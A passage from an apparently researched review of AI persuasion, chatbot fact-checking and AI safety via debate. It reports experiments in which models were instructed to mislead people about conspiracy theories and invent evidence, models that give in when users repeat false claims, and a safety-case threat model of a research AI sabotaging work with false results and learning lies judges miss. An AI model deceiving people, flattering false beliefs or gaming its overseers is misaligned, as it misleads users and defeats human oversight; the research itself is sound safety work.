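The last three systems in the table had explicit permission to invent evidence. GPT-5.2 did too, but it mostly refused to argue for the theories and argued against them in most conversations. Belief fell by 14 points among the people whose belief it was supposed to raise. Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate claims reduced its ability to mislead people by about two-thirds but barely changed its ability to correct them. One reason it misled people less is that it sometimes started collecting accurate facts for a theory and ended up arguing against it.

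Accurate claims can still mislead. When standard GPT-4o argued for the theory, it raised belief by 11.5 points even in the quarter of its conversations with the most accurate claims. The AI could mention only the suspicious facts and leave out the innocent explanation, so a fact-checker who checked each claim separately might find little to correct.

In the first experiment, participants also rated the misleading arguments as stronger than the honest ones (4.11 against 3.84 out of 5) and found the AI more collaborative when it misled them. A model trained on those ratings would learn to mislead. But across all four experiments, counting only conversations in which the AI followed its instructions, people rated the AI slightly higher when it argued against the theory.

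The effect on what people said they would post in public favoured the truth much more. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation. When the AI had argued against the theory, the proportion willing to share a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points. When Claude and Grok argued for the theory, that proportion rose by less than 9 points, an increase that could be due to chance. People's concern for their reputation may explain this, as Martel and Rand suggested for warning labels.

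The researchers chose these participants because they were undecided. Their political identity didn't predict how much the AI could change their views, but people who doubt a theory have little loyalty to it. We therefore can't tell from these experiments whether AI could persuade a committed party member to believe a falsehood that embarrasses the party.

### When an AI fact-checker is wrong

No one in those experiments asked the AI for a neutral fact-check. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of showing people one. They showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines. Half were true, and equal numbers favoured each party. Some people saw a ChatGPT 3.5 fact-check under every headline, some saw human fact-checks, and some saw none.

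ChatGPT correctly labeled 18 of the 20 false headlines false and the other two uncertain. It did much worse with true headlines, labeling three true, four false, and 13 uncertain. People who had to read these checks were no better at telling true headlines from false than people who read none. Their average discernment was 4.5 percentage points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. Human fact-checks raised discernment by 18 points, mainly by making people believe more true headlines.

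When ChatGPT wrongly called a true headline false, belief in the headline fell by nearly 13 points. When ChatGPT said it was unsure about a false headline, belief rose by 9 points. DeVerna and colleagues treat this increase as a harm, and for those headlines it was. But 13 of the 15 headlines ChatGPT was unsure about were true, so someone who noticed this pattern would have been right to take "unsure" as a sign that a headline was probably true.

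The headlines' politics had little effect on these main results, so group protection is a poor explanation for the failure. People partly followed a checker that was often wrong or unhelpful.

In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, 705 people questioned newer chatbots, which ran on GPT-5.1 and searched the web. Afterwards, participants trusted false headlines less and true headlines more, though the experiments had no separate control group. As with older systems, people also changed their ratings when the chatbot was wrong or reached no conclusion. A better model reduces this harm by making fewer mistakes, but it doesn't make people better at noticing them.

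Current chatbots' accuracy on political facts depends heavily on what people ask them to do. In the experiments on conspiracy theories, 4.5% of standard GPT-4o's checkable claims were false when it argued against a theory. Only 3.6% of GPT-5.2's were false even when it was told to argue for one, while Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly produced falsehoods when they were allowed to. Lin and colleagues found that chatbots supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries they studied. As a commentary quoted by Nature Asia notes, such uneven errors occurred even when the chatbots were explicitly told to be truthful.

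Users can sometimes get an AI model to confirm a falsehood by repeating it. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a test of seven models in which a user kept repeating a false statement, such as that a square has five sides. The models agreed in 0.08% to 12.3% of their responses, depending on the model. A party member who dislikes a correction and keeps objecting might therefore get a weaker model to withdraw it.

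### Whether truth or fluency persuades

Fluent writing has little effect by itself. The chatbot in *Just the Facts* that had to argue without facts could write as smoothly as the others, but it produced only about a third of the standard effect. People usually can't check a claim in the middle of a conversation, so they respond to whether it looks like relevant evidence rather than directly to whether it is true. An invented statistic can look just as relevant as a real one.

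*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems persuaded people more reliably than professional canvassers and world-championship debaters, even when the experts chose the topics and prepared in advance. The AI systems' advantage seemed to come from supplying more information faster. After coaching, the experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and message length.

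Adding more information to an argument can make it less accurate. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025) reports that in an earlier set of experiments, the most persuasive AI arguments about political issues tended to be the least accurate. David Rand, who worked on that research, told Science News that "it's not like lies are more compelling than truth" (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). A system that has to keep producing claims may run out of good ones. The figures for conspiracy theories fit this explanation, since the share of false claims was about twice as high for Gemini 3 Pro as for Claude Opus 4.6, and Gemini raised belief less.

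Truth has some advantages, though. Corrections are less persuasive without their facts, as are deceptions without their lies. In the first experiment on undecided people, 16% of those who heard the case against a theory moved at least 40 points towards the AI's side, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. But these advantages do little to protect a listener who hears only one system and can't tell whether it is honest. A general warning about AI persuasion, like those tested in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), would help people resist a deceptive system but might also make them resist an honest correction.

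Hearing a rebuttal helps more. After the misleading conversations in the first experiment, Costello and colleagues told participants that the AI had misled them, and a second conversation corrected its false claims. Belief fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below its level before the misleading conversations. But those participants had no group to defend, and the researchers had told them which conversation to distrust, whereas a judge who hears two AI systems disagree has to decide that alone.

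## Whether it matters which AI system speaks

Most participants in the experiments on conspiracy theories had little reason to connect the chatbot with a political party. Outside an experiment, people may have strong opinions about a chatbot's name and owner.

People might listen to a machine more fairly than to a person. Psychologists use the term "machine heuristic" for the habit of assuming that computers are objective and accurate. A Republican who suspects that a human fact-checker votes for Democrats may not suspect software of taking sides, and conceding a point to software may feel less like losing to a rival. If so, AI corrections should provoke less distrust and less identity-protective cognition.

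The opposite expectation is that AI products will come to have party labels, as newspapers did, and that people will then treat them as partisans. Some politicians encourage this. Molloy (2026), in *The Right’s “Liberal Bias” Con Is Alive and Well*, criticises Vice President JD Vance for warning that the people who build AI will push their politics into every answer, while apparently making an exception for Musk. The suspicion has some basis. Syzov (2026), in *Grok chooses Republicans and OpenAI chooses Democrats* (in Ukrainian), describes a test in which researchers made two models name a candidate in nearly 500 American races. Grok 4.7 named the Republican in 92% of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol named the Democrat in 97%. The researchers used the developer interface, and the ordinary apps refused the same question. An OpenAI spokesperson objected that the test did not reflect what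 people see in ChatGPT.

Both expectations could be right. People may give an unfamiliar AI system the benefit of the doubt, then withdraw it when they learn which side it seems to favor.

### Chatbots with a political slant

*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, by Jiangen He, Benjamin Horne and Dorit Nevo, reports two experiments with politically slanted chatbots. One chatbot could search only left-leaning news outlets and the other only right-leaning ones, and each was instructed to express its side's principles. Participants saw examples of the outlets each chatbot used, such as MSNBC and The Guardian for the left-leaning one and Fox News and Breitbart for the right-leaning one. A blue or red badge also marked the leaning of each source a chatbot cited. Participants were not told that the chatbots themselves were liberal or conservative, but most recognised which side each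 was on.

In the first experiment, 412 Americans rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale. Half the headlines were true, and equal numbers favoured each party. Participants then questioned one chatbot about four headlines and the other about the rest, and rated each headline again. In the second experiment, 293 people picked one of the chatbots and used it for all eight headlines.

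| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | Change in trust, both chatbots assigned | Change in trust, one chatbot chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True | Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False | Unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

When a chatbot wrongly called a true headline false, people's trust in the headline fell by about as much as a correct verdict would have raised it. Such mistakes were fairly rare. The left-leaning chatbot judged nine headlines in ten correctly, and the right-leaning one slightly fewer.

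The chatbot's politics made little difference. Trust in false headlines fell by about the same amount whichever side the chatbot seemed to be on. For true headlines, the chatbot's politics mattered only when the headline was far from the participant's own politics. For example, when a conservative reads a true headline that pleases Democrats, confirmation from a chatbot that seems left-wing raises their trust less than confirmation from one that seems moderate. In the researchers' statistical model, if the headline is four steps from the reader on a seven-point political scale, each further step between reader and chatbot reduces the gain by about a tenth of a point. This pattern did not appear in the second experiment, probably because most people had picked a chatbot close to their own politics.

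The theory of identity-protective cognition predicts that people will resist an unwelcome fact when it comes from a source on the opposing side, as in Kahan's vaccine experiment. But ordinary distrust predicts the same resistance. A biased left-wing chatbot would confirm good news for Democrats whether or not it was true, so confirmation from a left-wing chatbot is weaker evidence.

Another result might have helped separate the two explanations, but it is hard to use. He, Horne and Nevo write that in the second experiment, trust fell less for false headlines that favoured the participant's own side, although the coefficient they report implies the opposite.

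The lack of a control group matters less for comparing the chatbots than for the changes in the table, because everyone in the first experiment used both chatbots, in random order. A more important limit is that both were slanted but mostly honest. They had to consult fact-checking sites such as Snopes where possible, and they gave reasons and links. The chatbots were also new to the participants, who had never heard a politician attack them.

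### Grok, Perplexity and the effect of a name

Grok has a famous owner and a political reputation. Its rival Perplexity, which also answers questions on X, is less closely tied to either party. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted 1,671,841 English-language requests between February and September 2025 for one of the two to check something, or 7.6% of all interactions with them. (Wack and Warren cite 1.5 million, from a later version of the paper.) The requests were mainly about politics, economics and current events. People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity.

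The researchers also ran an experiment with 1,592 Americans. Fact-checks from the chatbots changed the accuracy of people's beliefs by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other research. When participants knew which model had written the fact-check, however, their reactions split along party lines for Grok but not for Perplexity. A general dislike of machines therefore cannot explain the split, which is good evidence that people treat some AI products as partisans.

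This is weaker evidence that people were protecting their group, because a Democrat may have reasons to doubt Grok, such as its antisemitic posts, that have nothing to do with what other Democrats would think. A better test would vary which party the claim favors as well as the name of the chatbot. Someone who merely thinks Grok leans right should find it especially convincing when it confirms something awkward for Republicans, but someone who rejects it as the other side's product should give little weight to anything it says.

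A reputation for bias can make an AI system less persuasive. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT for three rounds about an economic misconception they held. ChatGPT changed people's minds less if they had been randomly assigned to first read a short message saying that it was biased against their side. A politician could therefore weaken an AI system's corrections by calling it biased, whether or not the accusation is true.

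This seems to conflict with the small effect of real slant in He, Horne and Nevo's experiments, possibly because their participants could see a chatbot's sources but read no warning that it would treat people like them unfairly. With such a warning, readers would expect errors without having to judge for themselves how much the slant of the listed outlets matters.

Learning that a message came from AI seems to matter less than learning that the AI is biased. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read an AI-generated message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model wrote it, some that a human policy expert did, and some were told nothing about the author. The message was about equally persuasive in all three groups. In three experiments with 3,978 people, Chae and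 Tewksbury's *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking* (2024) found that fact-checks still helped readers tell true information from false when they knew that AI was involved.

These results suggest that developers who collect human judgments can largely keep a company's reputation from affecting the verdict by not telling people which company's model they are judging. Hiding the model's identity isn't possible on X, where Grok answers under its own name.

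### How accurate people think the system is

If people resist corrections because they doubt the checker, proof that the checker is accurate should help. Amaddio, Goebel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking*, using a false report that a fall in gun ownership in Kentucky had brought violent crime there to its lowest rate in 50 years. An AI fact-checker replied that gun ownership had not changed, so it could not explain the fall in crime. This correction was unwelcome to supporters of gun control.

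Before seeing the correction, the 302 people in the first experiment guessed how accurate the fact-checker would be. The average guess was about 70%, but guesses ranged from 0% to 100%. After the correction, people still tended to believe the report more if it suited their views.

In the second experiment, 1,072 people saw the same correction. The researchers told some that the fact-checker was 67% accurate and others that it was 97% accurate. The higher figure lowered belief in the report by about half a point on a scale from −3 to +3. It also weakened the influence of people's views on that belief. The researchers estimated that the most liberal supporters of gun control and its most conservative opponents would end up 2.6 points apart when told the 67% figure and 1.7 points apart when told the 97% figure.

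The gap should have shrunk much more if people had believed the stated accuracy figures. By Bayes' rule, two people who think a claim is 80% and 20% likely to be true should end up 55 points apart after a system that is 67% accurate labels it false, but only 10 points apart if the system is 97% accurate. Participants probably didn't fully believe the higher figure. On a seven-point scale, they rated the reliability of the system described as 97% accurate at 4.99 and that of the 67% system at 4.53. Amaddio and colleagues acknowledge that some people may have dismissed a number that seemed too good to be true. Developers who want people to trust an accurate system may therefore have to show them its track record.

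The link between people's political views and their belief in the report was about three times as strong among those who already had low trust in AI as among those with high trust. Because trust wasn't randomly assigned, other differences between these groups may explain the gap.

The two sides probably disagreed about the report before they saw the correction, but the experiments had no group that read the report without one. Earlier experiments by the same laboratory did include such a group, and in it the correlation between people's attitudes to gun control and their belief in the report was 0.44. In the later experiments, where everyone saw a correction, the correlation was 0.34 with the less accurate system and 0.23 with the more accurate one. These figures suggest that the correction brought the two sides closer together, though comparisons between separate experiments are rough.

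The experiments also do not show whether group loyalty or prior belief kept the two sides in disagreement. Amaddio and colleagues averaged measures of each person's political ideology and attitude to gun control, because the two were closely related. When they treated the two as separate variables, they found few effects specific to either one.

People's opinion of the fact-checker depended partly on its verdict. In the first experiment, before the correction, liberals and supporters of gun control expected it to be more accurate than others did. In the second experiment, after the correction, these groups considered it less reliable than others did. Amaddio and colleagues point out that this could be bias or ordinary Bayesian reasoning.

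### AI compared with human fact-checkers

If AI's advantage is that it belongs to no party, it should help most with people who think human fact-checkers are against them. In the United States, Republicans are more likely to think so. Experiments comparing AI with human fact-checkers have had conflicting results on whether AI has this advantage.

University of Colorado Boulder's *AI fact‑checking works, but mostly for progressives* describes two experiments by Guohou Shan, Jason Thatcher and Sunil Wattal with 370 social media users in the United States and Britain. Participants saw posts about subjects such as climate change, vaccines, immigration and taxes. Each post appeared to come from a news source with a good or poor reputation, and carried a fact-check from an AI system, one from a human, or none. AI fact-checks lowered belief in false news more than human ones did, but mainly among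 progressives. Conservatives responded about equally to both and gave more weight to the news source's reputation. Thatcher suggested that conservatives trust people because people are familiar and predictable.

Hegemann (2025), in *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans’ engagement*, found a more hopeful result about conservatives. Hegemann recruited 1,450 Republicans and analysed the responses of 1,209. Participants saw a simulated social media feed in which fictional Republicans endorsed real statements by Donald Trump, most of them false. Some posts carried a label from an AI system, from independent fact-checkers or from Community Notes, X's system in which users write and rate corrections. AI labels reduced engagement (reactions, reposts and comments) with false posts the most. Labels from independent fact-checkers had no reliable effect.

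Trump's statements are closely tied to Republican identity, so this is a demanding test of whether people heed a correction. But across all types of label, engagement with misleading posts fell by only 1.8 percentage points, from 57.5%. Engagement is also a poor guide to belief, because people comment on posts they think are false and scroll past posts they think are true. Hegemann suggests that Republicans may see AI as less biased than human fact-checkers and other users. In support, He, Horne and Nevo cite an experiment by Horne in which warnings from a generic AI system worked especially well on people with little trust in news organisations.

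Attitudes may also have changed over time. Hegemann notes that in an experiment published in 2020, AI labels made Republicans more likely to share false information. Few people had used a chatbot then, but by 2025 many used one every day. The posts in Shan and colleagues' experiments came from the news of 2020 and 2022, so their results may also reflect earlier attitudes.

Two other experiments measured how credible people found a correction. In one, Myojung Chung and colleagues showed 645 Americans a false post about Democrats or Republicans, followed by a correction, according to a summary by the Institute for Public Relations. People found the correction less credible when it refuted a false charge against the other party. This bias was clear when the correction came from human experts and significantly smaller when it came from an AI system or a crowd of users, but people still trusted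 human experts most overall.

The second study, by Won-Ki Moon and Lee Ann Kahlor, used false posts that accused one party of wrongdoing over climate change, nuclear energy or COVID-19. According to the University of Florida's *Don't Believe Everything You Read Online*, the difference between welcome and unwelcome corrections was smaller when the correction cited AI than when it cited scientists.

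A smaller bias isn't always an improvement. Suppose people rate a human expert's correction 6 out of 7 for credibility when it is welcome and 4 when it is unwelcome, but rate an AI system's correction 4 in both cases. The bias disappears with AI only because people find welcome corrections less credible, and they are no more willing to accept unwelcome ones. Something like this may explain part of Chung and colleagues' result, since they found that people trusted human experts more overall. Moon and Kahlor's result is more encouraging because their participants also placed less trust in false stories that benefited their own party once an AI fact-check had refuted them.

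### Whom the system cites

An AI system rarely relies on its own authority alone, because it can choose a source to cite. Zhu, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Citation Choices in AI-Generated Fact-Checking*, showed 682 Americans partisan misinformation followed by an AI verdict that cited a source from the participant's side, a source from the other side or a third party. Citing a source from the participant's side made the correction more effective when the false claim favoured that side. For example, a Republican who believes a false story about a Democrat would be more likely to stop believing it if the AI system quoted a conservative newspaper.

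The choice of source helped only in some combinations. This fits Lee and colleagues' suggestion that partisans are more credible when they admit something awkward for their own side. The result does not show why people resist corrections, because quoting an ally should help whether they resist out of distrust or group loyalty.

Wack and Warren examined Grok's replies to requests for verification in January and February 2026 and found that only 30% named a source or gave a link. About 60% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest gave no support. A reader who distrusts Grok therefore usually has nothing else in the reply to rely on.

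### Why the results conflict

Part of the conflict comes from how much participants could see. A label gives only a verdict and the name of its source, so readers have to judge the verdict by its source. Participants in He, Horne and Nevo's study could question the chatbot and look at its sources, which may be why its politics mattered so little. Conversation does not remove the problem, though. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's study, a warning of bias reduced ChatGPT's influence even over three rounds of conversation.

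The experiments also tested different kinds of AI. Those by Hegemann and by Shan and colleagues used a generic checker that no politician had praised or attacked. Their results show what people think of machines in general, but are a poor guide to what people will think of Grok. A product that seems neutral now could lose that advantage if a politician attacks it or its owner joins a campaign.

Some experiments measured belief and others measured credibility or engagement, which can differ even in the same person. For example, a conservative could believe an AI fact-check no more than a human one, as Shan and colleagues found, and still be less willing to repost something an AI system had labeled false, as Hegemann found.

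Chance probably explains some of the conflict as well. Shan and colleagues had 370 participants across two countries, two political camps and several kinds of post, so their experiment could easily have missed any modest advantage AI had among conservatives.

The largest and most direct experiments suggest that corrections lose little or no effect when they come from a machine, but lose some when the source has a reputation for favouring the other side. Corrections from such a source can still work, since people in He, Horne and Nevo's experiments learned from a chatbot that they could see was on the other side.

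### Refusing a messenger and never asking it

All these experiments showed people the correction, so they can measure whether people discount its source but not whether they would have consulted that source themselves. Better evidence can persuade people who doubt the source, but only if they read it.

In He, Horne and Nevo's second experiment, participants chose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning chatbot to check headlines, after seeing examples of each one's news sources. 88.8% of liberals chose the left-leaning chatbot, and 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. More than a third of conservatives chose the left-leaning chatbot, as did 75.4% of moderates. Participants who chose their own side's chatbot may not have been avoiding unwelcome facts, since most people think the outlets they read are the accurate ones.

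In that experiment, letting people choose their chatbot did little harm. Their trust moved towards the correct answer about as much as that of people who had used both, because even the friendly chatbot was usually right. But people also believed the wrong verdicts, so a dishonest chatbot that attracted one party's supporters could mislead them without meeting resistance.

People on X choose which chatbot to ask for a fact-check every day, and the chatbots often disagree. Renault and colleagues found that when Grok and Perplexity had both rated a post, they agreed 52.6% of the time. In 13.6% of cases, one rated the post true and the other rated it false. If Republicans asked only Grok and Democrats asked only Perplexity, the two parties would receive opposite verdicts on about one in seven such posts, and the gap between them could widen even if no one resisted a correction.

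However, both chatbots were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate, so Grok does not simply tell Republicans what they want to hear. Republicans, like Democrats, were also more likely to ask about posts by Republicans, although this may partly reflect which posts are popular on X. In the later version of the paper, according to Wack and Warren, Grok's verdicts on 188 posts agreed with a professional fact-checker's 57.9% of the time, almost as often as the fact-checkers agreed with each other (59.3%).

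People who ask Grok to check a post are not always open-minded. Wack and Warren used an AI model to classify nearly 48,000 requests, and it labeled about a quarter as rhetorical or containing no question. Some people tag Grok to mock whoever wrote the post. They expect its answer to support their view and want others to see it.

A correction from Grok mostly reaches the person who asked for it. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) studied 169,137 exchanges from the spring of 2025, including many that had nothing to do with fact-checking. The typical reply from Grok had 44 views and received no likes, reposts or answers. About 77% of the users appeared in the data only once, but the researchers collected only a sample of Grok's replies, so this figure exaggerates how rarely people return. The person who asks for a correction often already doubts the post, while people who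 believe it have no reason to ask.

A Community Note works differently, because it appears under the post for everyone who sees it. But notes are slow and rare. Wack and Warren found one displayed under only 3.3% of the posts that people had asked Grok to check, and few of those notes had appeared before the first request to Grok. People may also be turning from notes to chatbots. According to Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou estimated that people requested, wrote and rated fewer notes in the three months after Grok's launch than they would have without it. People who want a fact-check now get one from Grok within minutes, but if Grok caused the decline in notes, people who would never ask for one are less likely to see a correction.

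## What debate assumes about the person who judges it

Unlike someone reading Grok's replies on X, the judge of a debate between AI systems has to hear both sides and choose a winner. The systems learn to do whatever wins, and Irving and colleagues argue that, with a good enough judge, this teaches the systems to tell the truth.

### Why honesty should win

In the version of debate proposed in "AI safety via debate", the two AI systems may choose the same answer, and the winner is the one the judge thinks gave the most true and useful information. The argument for debate rests on the claim that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

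If the claim is true, a debater that lies will usually lose, because its opponent can expose the lie and is rewarded in training for doing so. True answers are the hardest to refute, so the debater does better by giving one. The opponent faces the same incentives, so training should bring both to a point where neither can gain by changing its own strategy (a Nash equilibrium). Irving and colleagues hope that at this point both systems tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

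The claim about lies is partly about the judge, because a debater has refuted a lie only if the judge can see that the refutation succeeds.

The judge may not have to do much. One of Irving and colleagues' examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose a debater claims there are 169 primes below 1,000, when there are 168. The judge can't count them all. But the opponent can ask for separate totals below and above 500, and the debater replies 95 and 74. The first total is right, so the second must be wrong, and the opponent challenges it. The debater then has to split the 74 in the same way. After about ten rounds they are arguing about a single number, say 917, which the debater calls prime. The opponent points out that 917 is 7 × 131. The judge only has to add some totals and check one multiplication.

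Irving and colleagues generalise this using complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory computers need to solve problems. They prove that if the debaters play perfectly, a judge who can only make quick checks can settle any problem in PSPACE, the very large class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Without debaters, the same judge could settle only problems that are quick to solve. Irving and colleagues call this an analogy because real debaters don't play perfectly. The judge in the proof also differs from a person because it is "limited but free of error".

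### Random and systematic errors

Suppose the judge of the debate about primes makes a random mistake in one out of ten final checks. An honest debater then beats a lying one 90% of the time, so over thousands of debates, training still favours honesty.

Now suppose the judge is right about every number except 917, which they firmly believe is prime. A debater who claims 169 primes will win every time, because the argument always ends at 917, the only number the opponent can challenge. Anyone who gives the true total will lose. This judge makes far fewer mistakes than the first one, but trains the AI system to give the wrong answer.

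Irving and colleagues saw something similar in an experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that could see only six pixels of each image. When the pixels were random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. The researchers then had two programs argue for different digits by choosing which pixels to reveal, and the honest program won 88.9% of the time. Debate removed most of the errors. The judge's mistakes with random pixels had been spread over many digits, but the lies that succeeded in debate were mostly about 8s and 9s, such as passing off a 5 as an 8, probably because the rules did not let an honest debater reveal a blank spot where an 8 would have had a line.

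Party loyalty could give a human judge a weakness of this kind. The weakness would be easy to find, because anyone who knows the judge's party can guess which facts the judge would rather not accept.

### Belief bias

Irving and colleagues raised this problem themselves, asking whether "humans believe whatever they want to hear". They were concerned about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion seems true rather than whether it follows. For example, many people accept the argument that all flowers need water, roses need water, and therefore roses are flowers. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow, because dogs also need water and aren't flowers. The example also shows that belief bias doesn't have to involve a group.

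Debate is vulnerable to belief bias because each debate follows a single line of argument and the debaters spend their turns on points they dispute. An honest debater's case may depend on a premise that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't. For example, a judge might believe that violent crime in the United States has risen since the early 1990s and distrust the FBI. The honest debater cites the FBI's figures. Its opponent knows the figures are sound, so it argues about something else, such as which years to compare. Neither debater explains why the figures are reliable, and the judge rejects the honest debater's whole case.

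An honest debater could address the judge's doubt if it knew about it. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes an informal debate about theoretical computer science in which a non-expert judge believed the liar because of a simple misunderstanding of the question. The honest debater didn't know what the judge was thinking and never corrected the mistake. In the next debate, the researchers let a judge ask questions throughout.

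Irving and colleagues suggest other remedies, including training judges, choosing people who are less prone to belief bias, and taking a majority vote. They also suggest changing the instructions, citing Kahan's observation that people can score higher on science tests that ask about knowledge instead of belief. For example, a person who rejects evolution for religious reasons may still know the theory's account of human origins. Developers could likewise ask a judge which answer the evidence in the debate supports, instead of which answer is true. The judge could then give the right verdict without giving up a belief that their friends share. This should help most if the judge's problem is group loyalty.

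The debaters will also learn to influence the judge's bias. Irving and colleagues expect this to help if bias is easier to reduce than to increase, and to do harm otherwise.

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell argue that debate could produce unbiased verdicts if judges are biased but willing to adjust when someone points out the bias. But if judges happily accept whatever reinforces their bias, debate could make their verdicts worse than if they had answered alone. Irving and Askell suspect that debate helps when judges' ability is above some threshold and does harm when it is below. They stress that this is only an intuition and that the threshold could differ from question to question.

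Irving and Askell called for social scientists to run experiments, because studying AI systems can't show whether people are above such a threshold. They proposed looking for "superjudges", by analogy with superforecasters, amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals. They also wanted to know whether a good judge in one subject is good in others. This matters because researchers can test judges only on questions with known answers, while debate is meant to answer questions that people can't otherwise settle. If Kahan is right about identity-protective cognition, someone could judge debates about physics very well and debates about gun control badly.

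### When a longer debate helps

Kovařík and Carey (2019) model debate mathematically in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*. They propose measuring the quality of a debate's design by the accuracy of the most persuasive answer, because training will teach the systems to give that answer. If it is false, it does not help that most of the other persuasive answers are true.

The judge in the model starts with accurate probabilities and updates them using Bayes' rule. Even this judge can be wrong if the debate is too short. Suppose the answer to a question is yes only if five conditions hold, and each has a 50% chance of holding. All five do hold, but each debater can reveal only four facts. The honest debater reveals four of the conditions, and its opponent reveals irrelevant facts. The judge ends up only 50% sure of the right answer, though one more turn would have made them certain.

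Kovařík and Carey leave the effects of a biased judge for later research, but their model suggests how two kinds of bias would differ. When each piece of evidence is independent of the others, the judge's belief follows a simple formula:

final odds = starting odds × evidence for the true answer ÷ evidence for the false answer

In this invented example, the honest debater's evidence in each round favours the true answer by 4 to 1, and its opponent's favours the false answer by 2 to 1. Each round should therefore double the judge's odds on the true answer.

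| Judge | Belief in the true answer before the debate | After one round | After four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts neutral and weighs evidence fairly | 50% | 67% | 94% |
| Starts doubtful and weighs evidence fairly | 10% | 18% | 64% |
| Starts neutral but counts the unwelcome evidence as only 1.5 to 1 | 50% | 43% | 24% |

A long enough debate can overcome the doubtful judge's mistaken prior belief, but the judge who undervalues unwelcome evidence becomes more wrong with every round. Experiments with judges who merely hold a prior belief may therefore make debate look safer than it would be with judges protecting their group.

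Researchers have proposed ways to detect a failing debate. Kovařík and Carey show that a debate is probably far from the truth if it matters a lot who speaks last. Irving and colleagues suggest checking whether the judge's opinion is still swinging back and forth at the end. Neither check would catch the judge in the last row, whose belief moves steadily in the wrong direction whoever speaks last.

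### In what sense debate assumes rationality

The proof about PSPACE assumes a judge who never makes a mistake, but the practical case for debate only needs a judge whom good arguments can correct. The judge can start with a false belief, have biases, and be unable to find the answer alone. But after both debaters have argued as well as they can, the true answer has to win more often than the false one. This has to hold on nearly every question, because a high average still leaves some questions on which the debaters can learn that lying wins.

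Rationality doesn't guarantee success either, as Kovařík and Carey's example of the five conditions shows.

Debate needs a judge who picks the true answer, and a judge can accept corrections as fully as anyone does without doing so. For example, a judge whose confidence in a false answer falls only from 70 to 60 percent still picks it. Survey evidence that people accept corrections is therefore encouraging for debate, but it doesn't show that judges will pick the true answer.

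### How human error enters a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI system that does research inside an AI company. The danger is that the system might sabotage the research, for example by reporting false results. The researchers argue that debate could train it to be honest, that further training could keep it honest while it works, and that the company could tolerate the few errors that remain.

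To show that debate leads to the truth, Buhl and colleagues imagine a procedure that works through every possible argument and counterargument. At the end of each line of argument, it uses a verdict from a model that imitates a human judge. The full procedure is too large to run, so a real debate serves as a shortcut to the answer it would give. But if the human verdicts are systematically wrong, the full procedure gives the wrong answer, and so does a perfect shortcut, no matter how good the debaters are.

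Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to "wash out over the course of training", so they focus on systematic ones. These can arise when people misjudge the facts or when the model misrepresents what people would say. A model's own beliefs may also bias it. Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, found that language models gave inflated ratings because of their prior beliefs, including when they judged debates.

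Buhl and colleagues suggest measuring human error by holding trial debates in subjects such as mathematics, where researchers can check the verdicts. They acknowledge that the results may not carry over to questions that nobody can check. People may also have biases that researchers don't know about, and it is unclear how much systematic error would be acceptable. Buhl and colleagues expect good human judgment to be one of the hardest parts of the safety case to secure, and they say the overall argument is not strong with current techniques.

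They also limit the safety case to questions about AI research that don't involve value judgments, partly because they expect people to be less systematically biased about these. One of their examples asks how an AI agent should store information while using a computer. No political party has a position on that, so the safety case mostly avoids identity-threatening facts. It would not cover training a chatbot to answer questions about political violence.

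Researchers can share mistaken beliefs even about technical questions. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the luminiferous aether, a substance that nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light waves. Experiments and a better theory eventually led physicists to abandon the idea. AI developers may not discover a similar mistake until after they have released a dangerous system that they thought was safe.

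Three of the four researchers who wrote the safety case also worked on this more pessimistic paper. It argues that when developers train an AI system to win people's approval, its remaining mistakes will be the ones reviewers are least likely to notice. The concentration of successful lies on 8s and 9s is a small example of this. Bowkis and colleagues also doubt that existing forms of debate can handle conclusions that depend on many related pieces of evidence.

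### Breaking a question into neutral parts

Defenders of debate can reply that partisans don't have to judge the question that threatens them. If the question is which side of American politics has been more violent, two skilled debaters might agree on almost everything except what a court record says about one attacker's motive. The judge would then only have to read the record. Developers could even choose a judge who had never seen the original question, so that party loyalty would have little effect on the judgment.

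Kahan's experiment with the skin cream and the gun ban gives this idea some support. Politics affected how people read the numbers only when the numbers were about guns, so hiding the topic might remove much of the bias.

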